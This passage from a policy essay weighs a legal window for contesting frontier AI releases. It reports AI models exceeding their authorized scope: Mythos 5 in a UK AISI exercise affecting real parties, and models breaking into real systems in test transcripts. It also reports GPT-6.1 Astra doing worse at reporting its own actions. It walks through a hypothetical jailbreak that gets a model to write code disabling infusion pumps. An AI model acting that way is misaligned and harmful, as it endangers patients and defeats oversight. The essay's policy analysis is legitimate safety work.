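| People harmed by others' use | Possibly their lives or savings | Usually little until the harm occurs | Protection or compensation | Weak |
| Operators of critical systems | Cost of defenses and attacks | Detailed knowledge of their own systems | May want developers to pay for security | Uncertain, but better than most |
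| Rival developers | Market share | Expert knowledge of models and tests | Delay helps them | Injury is easy to show, but the law may not protect it |
| Safety researchers | Usually none | Independent test results | Recognition, funding and continued access | Weak |
| Employees | Their jobs, if they speak up | Often the most | Conscience, a grievance or valuable shares | Weak, except over retaliation |
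| Nonprofits | Their mission or their members | Varies widely | The cause, publicity and donations | Usually only through an injured member |
| State attorneys general | Residents and state systems | Can often demand documents | Public protection and reelection | Better, and state court may be easier |
| Foreign governments | Citizens and infrastructure | Some have testing institutes | May protect their own industry | Uncertain |
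| Public advocate | None of its own | Depends on staff and access | A legal duty, with pressure from whoever appoints it | Weak |

The people with the most to lose would have trouble objecting. A patient attached to an infusion pump may never have heard of the model that could be used against it. Among the private candidates, the hospital network is the best substitute because it shares some of the patient's risk and understands the equipment. But its interests aren't identical to the patient's. It might accept a developer's offer to pay for new pumps in its own hospitals and leave other hospitals exposed.

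Employees and researchers, by contrast, may know exactly what is wrong with a model but have no injury to show a judge. They may also depend on the developer for a salary or for access. Letting them give evidence to an advocate would help more than letting them sue. The advocate could repeat the university group's biology test and file the objection in its own name, and an employee could stay anonymous.

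Rivals know what to look for, and Amazon's report in June shows that a company with commercial interests can supply information that officials take seriously. But an agency can use a rival's evidence without giving the rival the rights of a party, much as the US trademark office does with letters of protest. The rival would then have less control over how long the case lasted.

Foreign governments are a harder case, because an attack using an American model could just as easily hit a hospital in Toronto. US courts generally let a recognized government sue over harm to its own property, but in 2000 a federal appeals court refused to let Mexico sue on behalf of Mexican workers at an egg farm in Maine. An agency could accept test results from a foreign institute without deciding whether that institute's government could sue. It would have more reason to be careful about what it sent the institute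 in reply, because the evidence needed to answer an objection might also show how to carry out an attack.

Users deserve a hearing too, including those who disagree with the objector. If the agency restricted a model because of the pumps, Legion would lose its drafting tools and another hospital might lose its triage system. Both could probably sue over the restriction afterward, but hearing them beforehand would let the agency consider a narrower remedy, such as blocking requests about medical devices while the developer fixed the safeguard.

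## What could objectors add, and what would they have to prove?

Hearing all these people would take time and money, so a contest window should bring some benefit in return. Supporters could claim four benefits. Outsiders might find flaws that the developer and the government had missed. By asking questions, they might also get developers and officials to give reasons in public. People affected by a release would get a hearing. And companies would rely less on private calls to officials, like the one that helped take Fable 5 offline in June. A window could deliver some of these benefits without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

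### Finding what the developer missed

Good evidence for the first benefit would be cases where an outsider found a serious problem that the developer didn't know about, and someone else confirmed it. Amazon's finding may be such a case, though experts disagreed about how serious it was.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is a clearer case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its findings on August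 4, eight weeks after the launch.

If every run had the same 21% chance of going wrong, a tester who tried only five would have seen nothing go wrong 31% of the time. An objector with a few hours of access could easily miss a problem this common.

Sometimes a company finds a problem because it is preparing to show its work to someone else. In July, Anthropic announced that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth incident in them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have overlooked the fourth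 incident for longer if it hadn't been preparing material for METR.

Developers also catch problems without outside help. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two of OpenAI's own tests, which covered whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its actions. A contest window would have added nothing in this case.

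One cancelled release doesn't show how often developers miss a problem or decide to accept it. Outsiders heard about the model OpenAI held back, but they usually can't see how close a released model came to failing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, says that Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. No outsider seems to have reported the gap either.

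These cases show that well-equipped outsiders can find problems. The British institute had a version of the model that the public never gets, and Amazon had its own security researchers. There is much less evidence for the broader claim supporters might like to make, that ordinary members of the public would find problems too.

### Putting reasons on the record

The second benefit would show up as a change in what developers claim or in what readers can conclude from those claims. METR's reviews of Anthropic offer some evidence of both.

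In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

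Why the risk is low matters for the next model. If good training keeps it low, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low only because the models are too weak to do much harm, each improvement makes the conclusion less reliable. Someone who knew only that both sides had said "low" would miss this difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An objector working from the public version would therefore have had fewer grounds for an objection.

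METR has also pointed out thin evidence. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. This suggests outside review can lead a company to revise its published case, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

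Not everyone considers METR an outsider. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to AI companies, and has only such authority as Anthropic can revoke. A contest window would let in reviewers the company hadn't chosen, but they probably wouldn't get the internal report, where METR found some of its best material.

METR (2026) wrote in a June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for finding misalignment than an assessment of one model when it launches. A misaligned model could do damage before release, while the company is using it only internally. A contest window is better suited to problems that begin with public access, such as weak safeguards against misuse.

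### A hearing, and fewer private calls

A hearing can be worth having even if it never makes a release safer, because objectors may see the process as fairer. Testing this would mean asking people who had objected and lost whether they thought the process was fair, and comparing their answers with those of people who could only send a tip. Abiri's argument about legitimacy suggests that people who had a hearing would rate the process as fairer, but it isn't based on data about model releases. If the main aim is to give objectors a hearing, a comment process with a duty to answer would achieve most of that with much less burden than a right to stop a launch.

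To show that a window had replaced private access, researchers would need to know whether formal filings or personal connections better explained what officials did. A window wouldn't stop a chief executive from calling a cabinet secretary, so Congress would also have to require officials to record such calls. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, officials who receive a private message about the merits of a case must already put it on the public record. With a similar rule for model releases, Amazon's chief executive could still have warned officials within hours, but Anthropic and its customers could have read a summary the next day and replied.

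### The rule that a release would have to break

OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had set that bar itself. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises the decision to shelve the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one making it. Without a public standard, an objector such as the hospital network can show that a model is worrying, but not that its release breaks a rule.

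Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, so Congress would have to choose among at least four possible standards before experts had settled on one.

#### Breaking the developer's own framework

A developer's safety framework is its published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to comply with theirs. An objector would have to quote a commitment and show that the developer hadn't kept it. This would be simple if the developer had promised to run a particular test on every new model and had skipped it for this one.

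Most commitments are less specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did, and a developer could reasonably object to being judged by other industries' standards. But they also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can launch the model without violating that commitment. More precise commitments are possible, since a company that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would score 54%.

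Even a threshold can be hard to enforce. Anthropic's framework has one for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed this threshold. METR couldn't be sure even with extensive private data. Its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. An objector with only public information would have had little chance of proving a breach in July.

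Developers can also change their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest framework abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 30 days to publish its reasons for a significant change, and the model might be out by then. A law could instead hold the developer to the framework in force when it announced the release. The law would also need minimum requirements, since developers that can be fined for breaking promises have a reason to make fewer of them.

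#### A false or incomplete safety report

The U.S. House bill would forbid a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about anything its transparency report must cover. Reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt. The university group's worrying biology results might show that the developer's report was wrong, but to prove that the developer knew, the group would probably need an employee's testimony or internal messages. A company can also give too favorable a picture without lying, as with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters.

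It is easier to prove that a report is incomplete. The bill lists what the report must contain, so an objector could check the report against the list and point to a missing assessment. The rules for a contest window could treat honest errors the same way, requiring a correction without a finding of blame. The remedy would be modest, but an official could order it in days.

#### A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards

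This ground for objecting fits the hospital network best. The network would have to show that the model can do something dangerous, that the safeguards fail to prevent it, and that the model gives attackers more help than they already have. Congress or an agency would need to list which capabilities count as dangerous.

The last part is likely to cause the most argument. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk involving a cyber weapon generally requires help that "is not publicly available". The bill also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. Anthropic's defense in June pointed to other available models, so it would fail under this exclusion, at least, while pointing to an instruction manual on a public website might succeed. The distinction is sensible because otherwise each developer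 could excuse a flaw by pointing to a competitor with the same one.

#### Benefits that don't outweigh the catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Licensed assessors would apply this test to the largest developers. The bill doesn't directly forbid releasing a model that fails, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when developers must take corrective action.

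A rough calculation shows why an objector would struggle to prove that a release fails the test. The attack in the earlier example would kill 3,300 people. At $13 million per life, close to the figure that the US Department of Transportation has used, it would cost about $43 billion. If the model's benefits were worth $1 billion, the release would pass the test at a 1% chance of an attack (an expected cost of $430 million) and fail at 10% ($4.3 billion). The threshold is about 2.3%, and nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack that precisely.

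The benefits are no easier to estimate. An objector who wants a one-month delay should only have to show that the delay outweighs what people lose by using the previous model for another month, not all the benefits the new model will ever bring. The developer would presumably prefer to count all of those benefits.

This test is therefore a poor way to decide which objections to hear. It would be more useful for choosing a remedy once someone has established a specific flaw. Incomplete reports and unaddressed capabilities are better initial grounds for an objection, because an objector can point to a missing page or a working attack.

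### One objection from claim to remedy

If Congress adopted the third ground and the hospital network used it, the network would claim only that rewording a request gets the model to write code that disables one type of infusion pump.

The network's engineers first ask for the code in plain language 50 times, and the model refuses every time. With the new wording, it writes code in 38 of 50 attempts. They test these programs on a pump that isn't connected to a patient, and 22 stop it or change the dose. Then engineers of similar skill spend two days on the same task with a search engine but no AI model, and fail. The network sends the agency the exact wording, the model version and settings, and all 100 transcripts, including the failed attempts.

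To decide whether an objection meets the threshold, the agency could ask whether its own staff can repeat the result, whether the harm would be serious, and whether the model's help is hard to get elsewhere. The network would not have to prove that anyone is planning an attack. If agency staff got working code in eight of 20 attempts, the case would go ahead.

Failing to repeat the result would be weaker evidence than repeating it. If a bypass worked in 1% of attempts, officials would miss it 82% of the time in 20 trials, and they would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Attackers can make thousands of attempts, so a rule that required a flaw to appear in most trials would exclude some dangerous flaws.

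Once an objector makes the threshold showing, the burden should move to the developer, which knows more about its own safeguards. The developer might show that the pump's manufacturer has already fixed the weakness, or that users who make such requests are caught by the developer's monitoring and banned. The ban would be less convincing as an answer if an attacker could get working code first.

As a first remedy, the developer could patch the safeguard. The agency would then test the patch with wordings the developer hasn't seen, because blocking only the reported phrase would be almost useless. If the patch fails, the agency could restrict access. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could already cover particular users, purposes or channels, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. An order modeled on them could block work on medical devices for the general public but allow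 it for vetted security teams. Refusing the release would be a last resort for a hosted model, though it might be the only remedy for open weights.

The university group would have a harder time. It can't build a pathogen to find out whether the model's instructions work, so it would have to use substitutes, such as asking specialists to grade the answers. The developer could hire other specialists who graded them differently. For claims like this, a threshold showing might require both sides to agree on the grading method before anyone saw the results.

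### Who could decide?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, is the obvious candidate to repeat the hospital network's test. But it would not be a neutral judge if it had tested the model before launch and found nothing wrong, because it would be ruling on a complaint about its own work.

CAISI might also lack the resources. In fiscal 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. To count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, more than 300 times as much per year. CAISI's funding may have changed since, but it would have to grow enormously to match the spending of even one company it examined. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its own institute.

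Staffing is a related problem. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team (Akinai 2026, *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access*, in Japanese). An agency that wanted a team of that size at each of five developers would need 30 skilled people in place before its first objection.

The new Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could use outside staff to get around this, by ordering a licensed assessor to reproduce earlier findings or check that a very large developer had fixed a problem. An objection could prompt such an order, but the bill wouldn't require one. The bill also appropriates no money for the office, and the annual fee for large developers covers only the cost of registering them.

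A court would be more independent than either, and judges are used to deciding whether a company broke a promise or misled the public. But a judge can't test a model, so a dispute about a dangerous capability would become a contest between paid experts. An expert panel could run the tests itself, but finding independent members would be hard, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or have friends who do.

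Dividing the work among a panel, an agency and a court seems better than giving it all to one of them. A small panel of people who had not worked on the model could repeat the test and publish the results. The agency could then choose the remedy, and a court could check that the agency had followed the law. The panel would need a computing budget. It would also need the power to make the developer keep an unchanged copy of the model, because the disputed version might otherwise be gone before anyone tested it.

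Most objectors, though, would have no access to the model before launch, so they could challenge the reasoning in the developer's safety report but couldn't run experiments. Even with early access to the ordinary product, a tester who sees the model refuse a request learns only that the safeguards worked that time, not what the model could do if someone got past them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers voluntarily provided access to internal models, raw records of the models' reasoning, and other private information. Few hospitals could expect the same access.

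An objector could instead write a test and have the panel run it. That would work for the university group, which already has a set of biology questions and only needs the model's answers. It would be less useful to the hospital network, whose staff found the bypass by trying one wording after another. To find the next bypass before launch, they would need to use the model themselves.

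## How long could a window last, and should the release wait?

Outsiders need time to find a bypass, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. Fable 5 reached the public on June 9, 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic followed it with Fable 5.1 in September (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days after Fable 5. A 30-day window would take up about a fifth of that time. A nine-month window, like the one for challenging a new patent, would stay open until March 2027, four months after Fable 5.2 came out.

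METR measures the pace of progress by models' time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows by about 5% in a week, 21% in 30 days and more than fivefold in nine months.

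The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because one kind of systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time matters more for a contest window, and a 10% change in it would leave the 30-day growth between 19% and 23%. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

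Longer tasks don't automatically mean more danger. But when progress is fast, users miss a bigger improvement with each day of waiting, and test results become outdated sooner. An objector who spent nine months proving a flaw in Fable 5 would still have to show that the current model shared it.

### When is the wait worth it?

A simple rule gives a rough idea of what a window would have to achieve. It pays for itself if

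qH > cT + rcD

Here q is the chance that the window prevents a harm everyone would otherwise have missed, and H is the size of that harm. Every release waits T days, and each day of delay causes a loss of c. The chance that an objection stops a release without good reason is r, and such a stop lasts D days.

The following figures are invented. Suppose q is 1%, c is $20 million, r is 10% and D is 60 days. A 30-day wait then costs $600 million, and unjustified stops add an average of $120 million. Since the window prevents a harm only once in 100 releases, that harm must exceed $72 billion for the window to be worth its cost.

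| Wait before release | Cost of waiting | Average cost of unjustified stops | Harm must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $600 million | $120 million | $72 billion |
| 7 days | $140 million | $120 million | $26 billion |
| No extra days, because the window runs alongside planned testing | $0 | $120 million | $12 billion |

The attack that would kill 3,300 people, at a cost of about $43 billion, would justify the seven-day wait but not the 30-day one. If q were 2% instead of 1%, it would justify both. Nobody can estimate q that precisely, so we can't use the rule to decide how long a window should be.

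It is more useful for showing where the costs come from. When the window runs alongside testing, the whole cost comes from unjustified stops, so deciding objections faster would help more than shortening the window. If the agency could resolve an unjustified objection in 10 days rather than 60, the threshold would fall from $12 billion to $2 billion. But the window can run alongside testing only if outsiders test something close to the finished product. If the developer rewrites the safeguards in the last week, the hospital network will have spent its time attacking an outdated version.

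The rule treats q as fixed, but people find fewer flaws in a week than in a month. If a seven-day window caught half as many, q would be 0.5% and the threshold would rise from $26 billion to $52 billion. The rule also doesn't account for who bears each loss. The developer loses sales during a wait, but much of the risk of not waiting falls on the patients attached to the pumps.

The harm from delay is also hard to estimate. Security teams waiting for a better model may leave vulnerabilities unfixed that it would have helped them find, and those losses don't appear in the developer's accounts. But if every release waited 30 days, each model would still have as long on the market before its successor arrived. The lasting effect would be that everyone used models a month older than they could have, which may be a smaller loss than a fifth of a model's sales.

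Finally, the rule leaves out the value of a fair hearing and published reasons, as well as what the agency and the objectors spend. It also leaves out flaws that a developer fixes because it expects an objection, an effect that was hard to measure in the studies of environmental delay too.

### Can anyone undo the release?

The case for waiting is much stronger when nobody can restrict the model later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flaw would cause $4 billion of damage a month for a year, or $48 billion. If the developer hosts the model and an objector can get the flaw fixed within a month of launch, a window before launch prevents only the first month's $4 billion of damage, which is below even the lowest threshold in the table. If the developer publishes the weights, the window could prevent the full $48 billion, which is enough to justify a seven-day wait.

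But if the agency took a year to rule on the objection, the hosted model would do as much damage as the open one. Delaying the release may make sense even for a hosted model if it has a capability that could cause a disaster in the first week.

Gathering evidence is also harder after a model's weights are openly released. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal legislation, would make companies report serious incidents involving deployed models. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that these rules largely miss open models, because the developer can't observe the incidents. An objector who relied on a later window might therefore have little evidence to file.

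### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets some customers use the model while others look for problems. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June worked a little like this. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the government's request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

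Selling a preview to some customers makes the wait cheaper. If those customers accounted for a quarter of the model's value, the daily cost of delay in the invented example would fall from $20 million to $15 million. The harm needed to justify a 30-day wait would fall from $72 billion to $54 billion, assuming the preview continued during any stop.

But whoever chooses the customers also chooses the testers. Companies that want good relations with the developer may be reluctant to file an objection, and a group that has criticized the developer may not be chosen. A law could reserve places for independent testers and for operators of critical systems such as the hospital network.

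Staging can help with open weights too, because a developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, leaving eleven days in between. A proper test would require more than ordinary access to the hosted version. Testers would need permission to retrain a copy and see what it could do without its safeguards, as anyone who downloaded the weights could.

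### What counts as a new model?

If Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 had each needed a 30-day wait, Anthropic would have waited a total of 90 days to launch three models in five months. It might have saved up its improvements for fewer, larger releases, which would be harder to test and to undo. To avoid this, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation.

A threshold based on the previous version would be easy to get around. Suppose only a model that scored 50% higher than its predecessor needed a new window. A developer could release two updates that each improved the score by 40%, for a total improvement of 96%, without triggering a new window. It would be better to compare each version with the last one that went through a window.

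A release can change more than capability. Anthropic said it took steps in Fable 5.1 to address customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The hospital network wouldn't care about the price, but a change to the safeguards could matter more to it than any gain in coding skill. Extending access to more users could matter just as much. But an urgent fix should never have to wait. If the developer had to leave the pump flaw in place for 30 days while people considered the patch, the window would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

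An agency might also take too long to update the threshold. Under the ordinary process for a major federal rule, White House review of the proposal can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and White House review of the final version can take another 90 (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). That could add up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule, whereas Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5 after 153 days.

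Mark and Scher suggest that Congress exempt some of the agency's decisions from White House review. Cutting public comment as well would be riskier. Khan argues that open consultation helps prevent the companies with the most technical knowledge from shaping the rules to suit themselves. Congress could put the basic trigger in the law and let the agency update the list of tests more quickly, taking comments afterward.

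### Continued use inside the company

Delaying the public release wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally. The developer would therefore lose less by waiting, but the window would also prevent less harm, because an accident or theft inside the company could still happen.

Internal use may also widen the gap between what a developer has and what outsiders can test. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A developer could therefore spend a 30-day wait using the delayed model to build its successor, and might have little reason to care about the agency's ruling on the first model by the time it came.

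OpenAI proposes regular independent assessments that would cover highly capable internal deployments, even when no launch was planned. That would address the problem better than a longer window. An agency could also require a developer to report any major internal use of a model while its release was on hold, so that the delay did not give the developer a head start over the public.

### Rivals abroad

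Foreign developers might not have to wait. Rasser thinks Chinese companies may not be far behind Anthropic's Mythos 5, and notes that their models already cost less than American ones. He argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes developers, businesses and governments toward Chinese alternatives.

Rasser objects mainly to unpredictability, and he supports a scheduled 30-day review. Companies can plan for a known delay and include it in their prices, whereas the June shutdown cut off every customer without warning. He also thinks a US security certificate could attract foreign buyers, and compares it with FedRAMP, the program that gives cloud services a standard security authorization for federal use. That comparison is a bit optimistic, because FedRAMP helps companies sell to the government that runs it, while a buyer in Brazil could decide that a cheaper model was safe enough.

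The harm and the benefit of delaying a release both depend on the developer's lead. If the nearest foreign rival is four months behind, an American developer that waits 30 days is still three months ahead. If the rival is two weeks behind, it launches first. The American company then loses customers, and the delay prevents less misuse because attackers can get similar help from the rival's model.

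Congress could apply the same wait to any model offered in the United States, wherever its developer is based. OpenAI has proposed a more limited rule that would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation. Neither rule would prevent someone in another country from publishing weights, or do much to stop an American attacker from downloading them.

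### How fast could a review be?

Rasser proposes two tracks, both run by a new agency built around CAISI. The ordinary track is a pre-release review of up to 30 days, with outside validation and written findings. It would run mostly alongside the developer's own testing, so it should delay the release only slightly. This resembles the last row of the table, although a developer that had planned only two weeks of testing would still have to wait about two more weeks for a full 30-day review.

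The emergency track is for credible, acute threats. The agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would validate the finding, and a written determination would have to follow within 30 days. If the government missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Remedies could range from a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass to temporary limits on access for a high-risk capability with weak safeguards.

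Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the first review. That seems realistic for the hospital network's objection, but the university group's biology results would probably take longer because specialists would have to grade them.

The 72-hour check could have been finished by June 14 if it had begun when Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Officials could have restricted cyber work while leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. But Rasser's plan lets the agency decide whether to start an emergency review. The hospital network would need a right to request one, and an answer if the agency refused.

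Rasser reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. It has already done more than 40 evaluations. But if five developers launched models in the same month and each review needed six people, the reviews would occupy the entire staff. An emergency claim would then have to wait, or CAISI would have to pull people off another review.

#### If the agency misses its deadline

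OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. If it ran out of time for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty". OpenAI wants to keep an underfunded agency from delaying releases, which is a reasonable concern given how slowly the EPA has answered some permit petitions.

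Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and she suggests a time-limited extension instead. With the invented figures, a single 14-day extension would cost $280 million, but only when the agency was late. That is a lot for a developer to pay because the agency is short of staff. For a hosted model, it might be better to let the launch go ahead while the agency keeps reviewing. The extension is easier to defend for open weights because the agency can't correct a mistake after release.

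Either way, the clock should start only when the agency has full access to the model. Otherwise a developer could hand over the last documents on day 29 and launch on day 31. According to Khan, Anthropic has proposed a stricter arrangement than OpenAI's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. A missed deadline would matter more under that system because the evaluation would have more force. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines apply to emergency orders, not to a review before every launch, so they don't settle the issue.

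### Free speech and holding back a model

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. Courts call an order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint, and presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher judge such orders by a test from that case, whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

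That test is hard to meet but not impossible. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval system for AI models more leniently, as a licensing scheme. Licensing can also restrain speech, and courts have required four safeguards when it does:

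- The law must set clear standards for approving or refusing.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

These safeguards may not apply to AI, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. Mark and Scher think the training methods that engineers write and discuss are probably protected, but weights probably aren't, because they give instructions to a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. A developer would reply that a language model exists to produce text, so the government can't restrict the model without restricting the text. Mark and Scher favor limits on dangerous models, but they advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

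The safeguards may also be unnecessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning it regulates when or how people publish but not what they say. A seven-day notice period for every frontier model would have a good chance of qualifying. An order that held back a model because of what it wrote about pathogens might not qualify, and if it didn't, the government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

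National security can be such an interest. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving certain kinds of help to designated terrorist groups, even training in how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the danger from a model that helps people make biological weapons would compare well with the danger in that case, while a judge might find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

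Under these limits, a ban on "unacceptable risk" would give officials a lot of room to favor one developer over another. A safer standard would bar release of a model that has a defined capability and inadequate safeguards. An open-ended wait would be hard to defend as prompt. Letting the developer launch after a missed deadline would avoid that problem, and a short, fixed extension might also be allowed.

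The burden of proof is harder to settle. Once the hospital network had demonstrated a flaw, the agency could expect the developer to answer it. But if the courts treat the release as speech, the government would still have to justify any refusal to a judge, and the developer's failure to prove the model safe wouldn't be enough on its own.

An automatic stay would be even harder to defend, since a private party could halt publication before any official had looked at the evidence. It would be safer to let the hospital network's filing start a 72-hour review. The release would stop only if the agency then issued an order, with reasons that the developer could challenge in court.

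## How could rivals, paid objectors and mass filings abuse it?

If the rules let any filing automatically stop a launch, a rival could delay a competitor's model with a weak objection. Courts might also strike down such a rule. Even without it, objectors could demand money to withdraw their filings, try to obtain a developer's secrets, or send more filings than the agency could read. Developers and officials could abuse the window too.

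### Delay by competitors

A rival gains from delay when customers who can't get the new model buy the rival's instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring in $300 million a month in sales, that a tenth of those sales would go to the rival during a delay, and that half of that would be profit. A month's delay would then be worth $15 million to the rival, while preparing a weak objection would cost it $100,000.

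| Effect of filing | Rival's expected gain | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the release for 30 days | $15 million | $14.9 million |
| Stops the release for 3 days while the agency checks | $1.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Stops nothing, but has a 1% chance of winning a 30-day stay | $150,000 | $50,000 |

A low filing fee with an automatic stay is the worst combination. The fee would have to be almost $15 million to deter the rival, and no hospital could pay that. Without the automatic stay, the rival in this example would still make a small profit on average. It would lose money only if fewer than about one in 150 weak objections succeeded.

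A rival that objects also risks having its own next launch delayed in return. That might discourage abuse, but it might also stop developers from objecting to each other's models at all. The agency would then lose some of its best-informed objectors.

Commercial objectors can win concessions without an automatic stay. In 2022, the investment firm Standard General asked the FCC, the broadcasting regulator, to approve its purchase of Tegna, which owned local television stations. Cable companies feared the deal would raise the fees they pay to carry stations. Their trade group, NCTA, and its allies asked the FCC to forbid the companies involved from negotiating fees jointly or sharing information about them, Communications Daily (2022) reported. In December, Standard General and its partners accepted five terms that NCTA had proposed, according to Cablefax's *TEGNA-Standard General Merger to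 Continue in 2023*.

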